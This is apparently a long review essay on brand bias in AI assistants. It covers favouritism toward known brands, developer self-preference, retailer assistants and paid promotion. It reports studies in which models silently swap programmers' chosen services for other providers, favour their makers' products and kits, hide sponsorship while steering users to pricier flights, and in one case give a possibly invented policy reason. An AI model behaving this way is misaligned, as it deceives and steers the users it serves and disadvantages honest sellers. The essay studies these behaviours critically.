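A product's page ranked 0.44 places higher with the true brand and product names than with invented ones, with a margin of error from 0.23 to 0.69. The brand name accounted for 0.30 places of this gain and the product name for the other 0.14. All four models favoured the true names, by amounts ranging from 0.24 places for DeepSeek to 0.57 for GPT-5.5. The effect was 0.68 places in fashion and beauty and 0.56 in insurance, but less than 0.3 in sport and travel. Rewriting the page's text without changing its facts moved it by only 0.02 places.

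The real brand's fame made little difference. The better-known brand typically had about 240 times as many Google searches as the less-known one, but pages carrying its name ranked only 0.05 places higher, which is within the margin of error. Pages with the less-known brand ranked a clear 0.19 places above those with the invented one. Rankings seem to have depended on whether the models recognized a name, and much less on how famous it was. "Less-known" is relative here, because the researchers took these brands from the assistants' answers in Study 1.

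The difference in tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with Study 1, where popularity mattered. To answer an open question, a model has to generate brand names, and it probably generates famous ones more readily. When it ranks five pages, the names are already on them. The same explanation fits Parikh's result that market leaders get onto the list easily but then have little advantage, although neither study tested it.

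### When the products differ in quality

A gain of 0.44 places looks small beside the result in *Incumbent Advantage*, where the real skincare brand won all 670 trials against invented brands. The results differ because the skincare listings were identical apart from the name, while the five pages in the Italian study came from different companies and differed in many other ways that the models could weigh.

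The skincare researchers then varied the quality of the listings. In head-to-head choices, the real brand won about 97% of the time when both listings were equally good or equally bad, but only 3% of the time when the invented brand had clearly better ratings, price and reviews.

The invented brand won 6% of the trials when ratings were equal and 64% when it led by 0.1 stars, the smallest advantage tested. The figure of 0.075 stars for an even split comes from drawing a straight line between those two points.

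But that figure is an average over three models with very different results. With the 0.1-star advantage, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 83% with Gemini 3 Flash, and only 22% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Larger rating advantages never raised Claude's figure above about 42.5%, so none of those tested brought the invented brand level.

In the last part of the experiment, models ranked ten products whose ratings, prices and reviews were good, medium or poor. The table shows the average rank, where 1 is best.

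| Quality of the listing | Real brand | Invented brand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medium | 1.50 | 5.62 |
| Poor | 9.61 | 9.98 |

The quality of the listing explained 82.4% of the variance in rank, the position in the list explained 6.5%, and the brand explained 1.2%. A name can win every trial when the products tie on everything else but still explain little of the variance across a set in which most products don't tie and quality alone can move a product from first place to last.

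The 1.2% also depends on the experimenters' choices. Averaged over the three rows, the real name was worth d = 1.5 places. A factor with two values contributes p(1 − p)d² to the variance, where p is the share of products that have the real name. If one product in ten has it, the contribution is:

0.1 × 0.9 × 1.5² ≈ 0.20

The paper's figures imply a total variance of about 16, of which this is 1.2%. If half the products had real names, the contribution would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.5² ≈ 0.56, or about 3%. If every listing were of medium quality, quality would not vary and so would explain none of the variance, but a real name would still raise a listing by four places.

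The influence of a brand name in a real shop therefore depends on how often the leading products are nearly tied. Shoppers and their agents need a tie-breaker when choosing among twelve phone chargers with similar prices and ratings, but not when comparing a $60 coffee machine with a $600 one.

When the researchers repeated the skincare test with charging cables and AA batteries, which are easier to compare on specifications, the real brands (Anker and Duracell) again won every valid trial among identical listings. An unknown cable needed about 0.13 more stars to match Anker, and an unknown battery needed 0.07 more to match Duracell.

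Models may favor known brands because they like those brands or because they distrust unknown ones. The researchers argue for the first explanation. They reason that a general penalty on unknown names would take a large advantage to overcome and would be the same size against every established brand. This rules out a strong penalty but not a weak one, and models might be warier of unknown cables than of unknown batteries. The name swaps in *The Popular Get More Popular* suggest the second explanation. If models were rewarding the reputation of particular brands, the better-known brand should probably have beaten the less-known one by more than 0.05 places. Both explanations may be partly right.

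### Brands and national origin

Assistants may also favour brands from particular countries. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, using a method they call ChoiceEval. They defined nine types of user, such as budget-conscious and environmentally minded people, and had GPT-4o write 23 questions for each type on each of ten topics. They put the 2,070 questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and extracted up to five recommendations from each answer. They ran the audit from Sweden, in English, in March 2025, so the models it covers are now old.

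Each model recommended certain brands to almost every type of user. Tesla appeared in 89% to 92% of the answers about electric cars, and Samsung in 91% to 100% of those about smartphones. Averaged over the ten topics, a model's most recommended brand appeared in 70% to 76% of its answers.

To compare countries, the researchers counted how many recommendations went to companies based in each region and took the logarithm of the ratio:

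ln[(US recommendations + 0.5) / (Asian recommendations + 0.5)]

The 0.5 prevents division by zero. They averaged this over the nine types of user. Converting the averages back into ratios shows how many times as often each model recommended American brands as Asian ones:

| Topic | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hotel chains | 11.1 | 12.7 | 6.4 |
| Running shoes | 7.2 | 6.8 | 9.1 |
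| Electric cars | 2.4 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Laptops | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Smartphones | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Rienecker and colleagues emphasise that, on average, the two American models favoured American companies and places more than the Chinese model, DeepSeek, did. For these products the difference is modest, and DeepSeek favoured American running shoes more than either American model did. The contrast was clearest for weekend city breaks, where the American models recommended US cities and DeepSeek leaned towards Europe. The paper's discussion describes the American models' bias as near or above 7 to 1 in every comparison, which doesn't match its results for electric cars, laptops or smartphones.

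A ratio of 1 means equal numbers of American and Asian recommendations, which isn't a sensible target if one region makes more of the good products. So the researchers also looked at market data, and report that four of the ten largest running-shoe brands by global sales are American, three are European and three are Asian, whereas the models recommended mostly American ones. This is better evidence of a skew than the ratio, but it exaggerates the gap because it gives Nike no more weight than the tenth-largest brand.

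The results for telephone services are harder to defend. Gemini and DeepSeek recommended Verizon in 88% and 86% of their answers, though Verizon doesn't sell mobile plans to households in Sweden, where the researchers were. The models may have had no information about the user's location and treated questions in English as coming from an American. GPT-4o, which wrote the questions, may also have worded them as an American user would. In either case, the cause would be a wrong assumption about the user rather than a preference for American companies.

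If so, stating the user's country should help, as it did in the experiment by Kamruzzaman and colleagues. *The Popular Get More Popular* also cites a 2026 audit in which open models from the United States, Europe and China each tended to favour brands from their own region when ranking products, and in which stating the user's location could correct this. An auditor should therefore test with and without a stated location before attributing a national preference to the model.

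### Whether favouring known brands is a bias

To call a skew towards known brands a bias, in the sense of an error or an unfairness, takes an argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Two products have the same price, rating, reviews and specifications, so they are equally good for the user as far as the assistant can tell.
2. An assistant should treat products alike if they are equally good for the user as far as it can tell.
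3. The assistant consistently prefers the one with the known name.
4. So the assistant is biased.

The experiments support the third premise well. The first premise is weaker, because a brand's name is also evidence about the seller. A company that has sold coffee machines for thirty years probably has spare parts, customer support, and a reputation to lose. An unknown seller may be just as good, or it may be a fraud that copied the specifications from someone else's page.

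Suppose two coffee machines, one from a known brand and one from an unknown brand, cost $150 each and have identical listings. If 2% of purchases from known brands and 5% of purchases from unknown brands go badly wrong, and each failure costs the buyer the full $150, the expected loss is $3.00 for the known brand and $7.50 for the unknown one. A careful buyer would want the unknown machine to be $4.50, or 3%, cheaper. More generally, when a failure costs the buyer the full purchase price, the fair percentage discount equals the difference between the failure rates in percentage points.

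In *Incumbent Advantage*, an unknown skincare brand needed a discount of about 7.3% to compete equally with well-known brands. By this reasoning, the discount is fair if unknown brands fail their customers about 7 percentage points more often than known ones, and too high if the difference is 2 points. Neither this study nor the Italian one compares the models' preferences with real failure rates, so they can't show whether the models give brand names too much weight.

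Choosing the well-known brand in every trial doesn't show that the assistant is biased. A buyer who thinks the known brand is even slightly safer should choose it every time if everything else is equal.

Still, several results fit poorly with the idea that the models are sensibly weighing risk. If they were, a brand's name should matter more when quality is hard to judge before buying, but unknown cables and batteries fared no better than unknown skincare at equal specifications. The results by sector in *The Popular Get More Popular* fit the idea somewhat better, since names mattered more for insurance than for sport. But the models in *Incumbent Advantage* often switched to the unknown brand when its description cited an invented clinical trial, which is the kind of claim a buyer worried about fraud should distrust.

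Readiness to switch brands for a slightly better rating is also ambiguous, since it could reflect open-mindedness or too much trust in ratings. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* cites earlier research finding that customer ratings often track objective quality poorly, even though agents treat them as nearly decisive. A long record in the market may well be better evidence than a 0.1-star difference. If so, Claude's reluctance to abandon the known brand could be the more sensible policy, and GPT-4o-mini's willingness to do so a mistake.

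An audit could test the risk explanation by adding the same retailer's guarantee to both listings, with free returns and a refund if anything goes wrong. This would remove much of the risk of buying from an unknown company, so a preference based on risk should weaken. Neither study tried this. Another test could compare a brand known for poor quality with an unknown one. If the model often chose the unknown brand, that would suggest it uses what it has learned about quality rather than merely favouring familiar names.

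An honest new company might sell a coffee machine made on the same production line as a famous one, with the same parts, price and warranty. The two machines are equally good, but the assistant has no evidence of this, so it treats the company like unknown sellers in general, which economists call statistical discrimination. The user gets a reasonable recommendation, but the company loses the sale for a reason unrelated to its machine. Whether this is a bias depends on whether the word covers unfairness to sellers as well as mistakes that harm the user. *The Popular Get More Popular* defines fairness as equal rank for equal content, which favors the seller.

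The preference for known brands hurts a new company more than the small size of the effect suggests. In the skincare experiment, an unknown brand could overcome a known brand's advantage with a slightly higher rating or 1.6 times as many reviews, but a new company has neither. It can only cut its price or offer something visibly better. If most of its potential customers used assistants that always chose the known brand when products were otherwise equal, it would make few sales at the same price, collect few reviews, and appear on few of the web pages used to train later models. Human shoppers also favour familiar names, but not all of them do so every time, so a new company can get its first reviews from those who choose it.

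## Preference for the developer's own products

When ChatGPT recommends ChatGPT, the cause may be that OpenAI trained the model, or merely that ChatGPT is the best-known chatbot. An auditor can separate these explanations by putting the same question to other companies' models. The difference between the models' answers gives the size of the developer bias:

developer bias = (how often the developer's model picks the product) − (how often other developers' models pick it, on average)

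Suppose the Pixel should get 20% of phone recommendations, but Gemini gives it 40%, and ChatGPT and Claude each give it 25%. Gemini is 20 percentage points too high, but only 15 of those points may be developer bias, because all three models share the other five, which may come from Google's fame. The 15 points could also come from a difference in training dates, so the evidence for developer bias is stronger when each company's model favours that company's products.

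A model may also prefer text that it wrote itself, but this is different from preferring its developer's products. If Gemini prefers its own description of a Samsung phone to a human's, that does not help Google's sales. Early experiments seemed to show that models prefer their own text, but *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that they confused this preference with quality, since a strong model that always prefers its own answers to a much weaker model's may be right. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* finds a general preference for text written by models, but no detectable additional preference for a model's own text.

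*Structured but Fragile* (2026) tested whether models score work differently when it carries their own name. Four models scored plans for defending against cyberattacks after the researchers swapped the labels, so that ChatGPT's plan carried Claude's name, for example. Over 108 comparisons, putting the judge's own name on a plan changed its score by 0.0 on average.

### Asking chatbots about chatbots

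In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour, including one they call brand bias. The brand-bias prompts ask about the quality of language models, such as which chatbot is the best available today, or for comparisons between AI companies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o flagged each answer that made the chatbot's own company, model or product seem better in any way.

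| Developer | Models tested | Answers marked as brand bias | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 4 | 31% to 64% | 52% |
| Google | 3 | 25% to 41% | 32% |
| Meta | 1 | 26% | 26% |
| Anthropic | 4 | 10% to 22% | 19% |
| Mistral | 2 | 1% to 8% | 5% |

These figures don't measure developer bias as defined above. The benchmark doesn't count how often Claude, for example, praised OpenAI, so it can't show whether OpenAI's models praised OpenAI more than other developers' models did. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and in 2024 a chatbot could defensibly put GPT-4 among the best available models. The marking was also unreliable. Agreement between the marking models and human annotators on this category was 0.44 to 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the Gemini marker was more lenient towards Gemini's answers than the other two markers were. This evidence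 doesn't support the abstract's description of some models as "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products".

Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, used benchmark scores as the missing standard of quality. They asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI products for coding, mathematics, science, general knowledge and operational tasks, and compared the rankings with the products' scores. All three companies' models ranked their own company's products too high, by an average of about 0.2 positions, and OpenAI's did so most. A model would average 0.2 if it moved its maker's product up one place in one ranking out of five and was accurate in the rest.

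Benchmarks are an imperfect standard, but without one an auditor can't tell whether an assistant is overrating its developer's models or ranking them accurately. Benchmarks measure the share of test questions a model gets right, while a person choosing a chatbot may care more about price, speed or tone. The top models also often have nearly equal scores, so an assistant that reverses two of them can be marked wrong by a full position over a trivial difference. Finally, an assistant's training data doesn't cover products released after it ends, so the assistant may rank a rival by last year's version.

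Comparing models removes some of these problems. Suppose the benchmarks rank OpenAI's products 0.3 positions too low because they ignore something that users like. Anthropic's and Google's models would then rank those products about 0.3 positions above their benchmark place. If OpenAI's model ranked them 0.5 positions above it, the developer bias would be the difference, 0.2. The benchmarks' error cancels because every model is compared with the same benchmarks.

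### Whose services the models write into code

A model that writes code often has to choose a provider for outside services, such as speech recognition or file storage. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 17,014 programming requests covering 30 kinds of application. Some requests were for new code, while others supplied code and asked the model to debug it, translate it into another programming language, or change it in some other way.

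In new code, the models relied heavily on a few providers. The Gini index of concentration, which runs from 0 to 1, had a median of 0.80. Google was the most frequent provider overall, but it also had more chances to be chosen, because its services suited 28 of the 30 kinds of application, compared with 20 for Amazon and 18 for Microsoft.

The researchers therefore looked separately at 15 kinds of application that all three companies could serve. Most of the models now favoured Amazon. The exceptions were Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which favoured Google in 8 of the 15, and Meta's Llama 3.1, which also favoured Google over Amazon. Gemini's choices are consistent with developer bias, but those of Llama and DeepSeek-V2.5 show that a model can favour Google for other reasons. DeepSeek-V2.5, a Chinese company's model, used Google's service in 98.6% of its speech-recognition programs.

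This is mostly a preference for certain large technology firms, and their size doesn't fully explain it. According to a report that Zhang and colleagues cite, Amazon had 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft had 23%. In the models' code for cloud hosting, Amazon's share was above 30% but Microsoft's was only 2%.

The models also replaced services that the programmer had already chosen. The study began when one of the researchers asked Gemini to fix a bug, and it rewrote the program to use Google's paid speech recognition instead of a free tool. The seven models made such replacements 11,582 times, in 2.0% of their answers to requests that included code. Google's services were the most common substitutes, accounting for 14.9% of the replacements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced services most often, in 3.9% of cases. In a separate test, 87% of participants didn't notice the change.

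An instruction to keep the chosen service cut the average replacement rate from about 30% to 10% on a smaller set of prompts, many of which the researchers had picked because they triggered replacements. Asking for a fair and objective answer didn't help, and the rate with that wording was about 44%.

### Telling a model who made it

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports the most extensive tests of how a model treats its maker, with 72 experiments and about 41,000 queries on eight models. Most of the experiments used a word-association task. The model gets two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of strongly positive and negative words, and writes one of the names beside each word. It scores 100% if it puts its own name beside every positive word and the rival's beside every negative one. A score of 50% shows no preference.

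On ChatGPT's public website, GPT-4o scored 90% against Claude and 98% against Gemini. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 87% and 97% on their own websites. But when the researchers repeated the test with GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, it scored 51% and 53%, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The researchers suspected that the system prompt was the cause. On the website, the prompt states that the model is ChatGPT and that OpenAI trained it, but a program that uses the API may not supply this information. Without it, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed unable to identify themselves. When the researchers asked them which version of Claude they were, both answered Claude 2.0.

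The researchers added one line to the system prompt telling GPT-4o which model it was. Its score against Gemini rose to 94% when it was told it was ChatGPT and fell to 0.2%, an almost perfect preference for Gemini, when it was told it was Gemini. The same effect appeared with Kingo, an invented model that GPT-4o can't have read anything about.

The preference extended to the companies. The table shows how often each model's word pairings favoured its true developer.

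| Model and comparison | Told its true identity | Told it was the rival's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Google | 98% | 10% |
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Anthropic | 91% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google over OpenAI | 85% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google over Anthropic | 74% | 13% |

The researchers also gave the models decisions to make, because matching words to names is very different from buying a product. In one, a software executive asks for an assessment of a new security product that runs on a particular AI model. In another, a hospital asks how safe a medical chatbot is. The models gave ratings on a seven-point scale. The figures below are the average rating of the product built on the tested model minus the average rating of the product built on the rival's model.

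| Model and product | Told its true identity | Told it was the rival's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, security software (rival: Gemini) | +0.12 | −0.28 |
| GPT-4o, medical chatbot (rival: Gemini) | +0.15 | −0.55 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, security software (rival: GPT) | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, medical chatbot (rival: GPT) | −0.06 | −0.33 |

Each row mixes the model's opinion of the two products with the effect of its assigned identity. If a true and a false identity move the ratings equally far in opposite directions, half the difference between the two columns is the identity effect, and their average is the opinion of the products. For GPT-4o and the medical chatbot:

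identity effect = (0.15 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.35

opinion of the products = (0.15 − 0.55) / 2 = −0.20

On this reading, GPT-4o's underlying preference slightly favored the Gemini-powered chatbot, but the effect of its own identity was larger and reversed the order. Gemini's identity effect on the same task was only about 0.14, too small to outweigh its underlying preference for the GPT-powered chatbot.

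These effects are much smaller than those in the word task, but they could still decide between closely matched options. The rating experiments included assessments of job candidates who had praised one model or another. Across all the rating experiments, Lehr and colleagues estimate that the option matching the model's assigned identity would win 65.6% of comparisons.

The models may only have been playing a part, since someone told to be ChatGPT might well praise ChatGPT. The researchers tested this by also telling the models to be neutral and unbiased, which barely changed the results. This test isn't decisive, because models often fail to follow such instructions. The agents in the ACES store, for example, kept their position bias when told to ignore position. Whatever the explanation, a preference that reverses with one line of text is hard to reconcile with a fixed goal of promoting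 one company.

The result also changes how to read *DarkBench*. Kran and colleagues sent the prompts without telling each model its identity. If GPT-4o didn't know that it was ChatGPT, it may have praised OpenAI's products because they were well known.

### When the proposals are identical

In *LLMs Play Favorites* (June 2026), Pinkowish tested newer models on a purchasing decision. A fictional company, Felloak, needed AI models for its software, and an agent had to choose among proposals from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai. The proposals had identical prices, speeds and benchmark scores and differed only in the vendor's name. Pinkowish rotated their order and ran more than 5,000 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 mini and the open model gpt-oss-120b).

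In some trials, the prompt named one of the four vendors as the agent's creator, usually falsely, and this changed which vendor the agent recommended. That agrees with the experiments by Lehr and colleagues. But both OpenAI models also strongly preferred OpenAI when the prompt didn't mention a creator, which GPT-4o had not done in the word task.

These models may have learned in training who made them, and so favour that developer without being reminded. Or they may favour the most famous of the four names, as models did with skincare brands. How often Claude and Gemini chose OpenAI from the same proposals would distinguish these explanations. Because the proposals were identical, even a slight preference could have produced a lopsided result.

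The order of the proposals affected the models' choices here too. Claude chose the first of the four proposals 33% of the time, the last one 37%, and one of the middle two 30%. GPT-5.4 mini chose the last one 40% of the time.

### The software around the model

A developer's app gives the model more than an identity. *The Quiet Bundling*, a 2026 set of experiments, tested Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and GPT-5.3 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, on 25 programming tasks. Each task required the program to call an AI model, so the agent had to choose which company's software kit to use. Claude Code chose Anthropic's more than 80% of the time, and Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time.

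The researchers then described the rival's kit as faster and better documented, citing invented figures. Codex mostly switched to Anthropic's kit, but Claude stayed with Anthropic's in 88% of runs.

Without Claude Code, the same Claude model chose Anthropic's kit only 22% of the time, and 16% when OpenAI's was described as better. In another experiment, agents chose a model to act as judge in tasks such as settling contract disputes. Claude chose itself in 92% of runs inside Claude Code, even though the prompt recommended a competitor, and in 7% of runs outside it.

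Claude Code gives the model a list of skills, one of which covers the use of Anthropic's kit. The skill doesn't tell the model to prefer Anthropic, but Claude's written reasoning in one run cited it as a reason to do so. The preference may be partly innocent, since a programmer who uses Claude Code is probably already an Anthropic customer and may find it convenient to stay with one supplier. But that can't justify ignoring evidence that the other kit is better, and it doesn't explain why Claude should be the judge in a contract dispute.

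An auditor who tests only the bare model could miss most of a developer bias that users of the shopping app would experience. Still, the auditor can't tell whether the bias comes from training by testing the app alone.

### Bias in the information instead of the choice

A model can also favour its developer without recommending anything. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years, using prompts in which the user mentioned in passing a possible investment in a particular AI company. The company's name shouldn't affect the forecast much, but Claude models gave a lower chance of a crash when the company was Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no such difference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more pessimistic when the company was Google.

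In another test, a user with an interesting job has a better-paid but duller offer from another company, and asks only for research papers on how much interesting work matters. One well-known paper argues that employees can make a dull job more meaningful by reshaping it, which supports taking the offer. Claude Fable 5 cited this paper in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. It also described the paper as more favourable to moving when the offer came from Anthropic. It did mention a possible conflict of interest in 55% of the answers about offers from Anthropic, which the other models almost never did.

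A shopping assistant built by Google might recommend the Pixel no more often than rival assistants do, but mention battery complaints about Samsung phones and leave out similar complaints about the Pixel. An audit that only counts recommendations would miss this. To catch it, an auditor could swap the brand names on two phones and compare which reviews the assistant quotes.

Labels made a difference in one of the tests by Betley and colleagues, but not in *Structured but Fragile*. They gave coding agents four answers to each mathematical question, all written by the same model but labelled as coming from different ones. Claude Code chose the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26%, compared with 25% for an even split. Codex treated those two labels equally on the mathematical questions, but preferred the GPT-4o label on a set of general questions.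 In a similar test for *The Quiet Bundling*, neither company's agent graded code meaningfully higher when the label named its own company.

OpenAI's models appeared the most biased toward their developer in *DarkBench*, in the rankings collected by Dubash and Friedler, and perhaps in the Felloak trials, but they were mostly neutral in the tests by Betley and colleagues. The studies tested different models, and Betley and colleagues developed their tasks mainly by testing Claude, which they expect to make Claude look worse than it would in a neutral comparison. OpenAI's fame may also explain some of the conflict, because it helps OpenAI when a model has to name or choose an AI company but has no obvious effect on a forecast about the AI market.

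### From AI services to consumer goods

Nearly all of this evidence concerns chatbots, programming tools and other technical services, because few developers sell consumer goods. It is weak evidence about whether Gemini favours the Pixel phone. A phone is less closely connected to a model than the model's name is, and it competes with brands that have strong reputations.

When Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, its word pairings favoured OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, over Google's, Sundar Pichai, only 38% of the time. When they told it that it was Gemini, the figure fell to 9%. The assigned identity made a large difference, but the model favoured Pichai in both cases. Similarly, Gemini might recommend Google's Pixel more often than other models do and still recommend Samsung phones more often than the Pixel.

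Amazon is the most interesting case because it trains models and also sells its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, in its own shop. Well before language models became shopping assistants, researchers studied whether Amazon favours those brands. For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) recruited 184 frequent Amazon shoppers in the United States to install a browser extension, which recorded 228,281 results from 3,019 searches in 2022.

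In searches that returned at least one Amazon brand, those brands appeared in 33rd place on average and other products in 43rd. But Amazon's brands were also cheaper and had more reviews, which could justify a better place. The researchers allowed for this with a regression:

rank = α × (Amazon brand) + β × (sponsored) + γ × (other features) + a constant for each search

The first two terms are 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. The other features include price, ratings, delivery speed and how closely the title matches the search. With only the constants and the sponsored term, an Amazon brand appeared 6.2 places higher than other products in the same search. Adding the other features reduced this advantage to 3.8 places, so they accounted for a little over a third of it. Sponsored products appeared 6.6 places higher than unsponsored ones, so Amazon's remaining advantage was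 about 59% of the advantage from sponsorship. Other famous brands, such as Duracell and Pampers, gained only 0.7 places, which is indistinguishable from zero, so brand recognition doesn't seem to explain Amazon's advantage.

The researchers couldn't observe how often people clicked on or bought each product. If shoppers who see Amazon's batteries tend to buy them, a ranking designed only to predict purchases would rank those batteries higher. Another study, *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (2023), found almost no evidence that Amazon favours its own products in unpaid search results, so this much-studied case remains in dispute.

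The evidence is clearer for the related products that Amazon displays beside an item. *When the Umpire is also a Player* (2021) found that sponsored suggestions favoured Amazon's own brands significantly more than unpaid ones. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024) reported that Amazon's own-brand batteries received an average of 520 recommendations in sponsored slots and 46 in unpaid ones. The size of a bias can therefore vary greatly between parts of the same shop.

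### Retailers' own assistants

Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus became Alexa for Shopping on May 13, 2026. According to Amazon, Rufus used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's own Nova model, and a custom model with knowledge of the shop's catalogue. If Claude wrote an answer that favoured Amazon Basics, the answer would promote the operator's product rather than the model developer's, and Amazon's instructions or product data would be a likelier cause than Anthropic's training.

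Findings about Amazon's search results don't necessarily apply to its assistant. Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's AI Doesn't Read the Rankings* describes the assistant's answers as about two-thirds decoupled from the search ranking. The assistant might therefore not favor an Amazon brand that ranks high in search, or might favor one that doesn't.

Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* describes the marketing company Jellyfish's comparison of toy recommendations from shopping assistants. Alexa for Shopping showed products from 177 brands, and nearly all of the products came from Amazon's own store. ChatGPT recommended products from 24 retailers, and Google's AI Mode recommended products from 37. Alexa's recommendations strongly favoured Amazon as a shop, but since they covered 177 brands, they are not evidence that it favours Amazon's own brands.

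A shopping assistant may recommend its retailer's own brand more often than the brand's market share would predict without preferring it, because the assistant can recommend only products it can find. Suppose the own brand makes up 5% of suitable batteries on the whole market and 10% of those in the retailer's store, and the assistant recommends it 30% of the time. That is 25 percentage points above the brand's share of the market. The store's limited catalogue accounts for five of those points, and only the other 20 could reflect a preference within the store. If the own brand made up 30% of the suitable batteries in the store, the catalogue would explain the whole difference.

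A limited catalogue and a preference for the developer's own store lead to the same narrow advice, but they need different remedies. Adding other shops' products would fix a limited catalogue, but an assistant that prefers its own store might still not recommend them. Amazon advertises that Alexa for Shopping can also shop from other online stores, so a limited catalogue may not fully explain the toy recommendations. An auditor could ask for some products that Amazon doesn't stock and others that a rival shop sells for less. If the assistant names the rival only when Amazon doesn't stock the product, it can evidently find the rival's offers but is leaving out the cheaper ones.

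To test whether an assistant favors its developer's own brands, an auditor would need pairs of products that are as alike as possible, such as Amazon's AA batteries and another brand's with a similar price and rating. The auditor would then compare how often Amazon's assistant and an outside model pick the Amazon product from the same list. A similar test could check whether Google's assistants favor the Pixel. The number of retailers in AI Mode's answers doesn't measure this preference, because Google could send buyers to 37 different retailers for the same Google phone.

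In July 2026, Erie Meyer and Zachary Harris of Columbia Law School tested how Amazon's Alexa for Shopping and Walmart's Sparky handled the origin of goods, according to HotHardware's *Amazon And Walmart AI Ignore 'Made In USA' Retail Fraud, Study Claims*. Both assistants could detect listings with an American-made claim in the title and a foreign origin in the specifications, but they didn't warn shoppers. Amazon's assistant also often blocked or restricted questions about goods made in the United States but answered the same questions about goods made in China.

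When the researchers asked why, Amazon's assistant replied that the policy protected overseas sellers' sales. According to Asianet Newsable's *Amazon, Walmart Face FTC Probe Call Over AI Chatbots*, Amazon denies intentionally withholding information about origin and says the assistant sends such questions to the product page for accuracy. The assistant's explanation is weak evidence of a motive, because it may have no access to the reasons for Amazon's policies and could have made up a plausible one. The different treatment of matched questions is better evidence that some restriction exists, though it doesn't show why Amazon would want one.

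## Preference for products the operator is paid to promote

An assistant may also recommend a product because the operator earns money when people buy it. The operator can arrange this without retraining the model by adding a sentence to the system prompt, such as "where suitable, prefer machines from our partner brands". The user never sees the prompt, so the recommendation looks like an ordinary one.

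### Why the cause is hard to see from outside

Suppose a retailer's assistant recommends one coffee machine in 60% of its answers. The model may have learned in training to favour that brand, or it may recommend the machine in only 25% of answers by default, with the operator's instruction to promote it adding the other 35 percentage points. The answers could be identical in both cases. Only the operator can separate the two causes by deleting the instruction and repeating the questions.

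An outside auditor has some indirect clues to whether a preference comes from the model's training or the operator's instructions. A trained preference should also appear when the same model runs in another company's app. It should last until the developer updates the model, whereas an instruction can disappear as soon as a contract ends. But the other app has its own instructions, and operators often don't disclose which model they use or when they change it.

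Even a complete transcript may not show whether a recommendation suited the user. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, gives an example with two pairs of headphones. Pair A scores 9 on one feature, here called sound, 4 on comfort and 6 on battery life. Pair B scores 4, 10 and 6, and costs slightly more. The assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more. A user who cares mostly about sound and one who cares mostly about comfort can both truthfully answer "comfort", so the two conversations are identical and the assistant recommends B in both. After a small deduction for price, B is worth 0.80 and A 0.53 to the user who cares mostly about comfort, but B is worth 0.52 and A 0.76 to the user who cares mostly about sound.

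Li then tested whether a commercial instruction would make a model ask such questions. GPT-6 Sol questioned a simulated user, and the same model then made the choice in a separate session with no information about the sponsor. Telling the questioner that the platform benefited from one product, but that it should stay helpful, changed none of the 40 choices. Telling it to leave out the rival's main strength raised the sponsored product's share from 40% to 70%. The users were simulated and the products were very simple, so the experiment shows that the method can work but doesn't show whether any shop uses it.

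### The sponsored flight

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) is the main study of paid promotion. It tested 23 models from seven families as the assistant of a flight-booking site. The system prompt told the model that the site earned a commission from certain airlines and encouraged it to prioritise their flights, without requiring it to. The user asked for a recommendation, and the options were a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost about twice as much.

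The researchers drew the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so a model's general preference for Emirates, for example, would affect its choices about equally with and without sponsorship and cancel out. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of user. Some users' messages suggested a well-paid job and others a poorly paid one.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time when results were averaged over richer and poorer users, but only 8 did so for the poorer users alone.

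In a second experiment, the user asked to book a flight with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. The researchers recorded whether the model brought up the sponsored flight and, if it did, whether it described that flight more favourably and hid the sponsorship. The table gives the average for the first experiment and the range across user types and reasoning levels for the second.

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Brought it up unasked | Described it more favourably | Didn't disclose the sponsorship |
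| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 93–97% | 35–38% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 31–99% | 53–77% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–94% | 18–51% | 81–99% |
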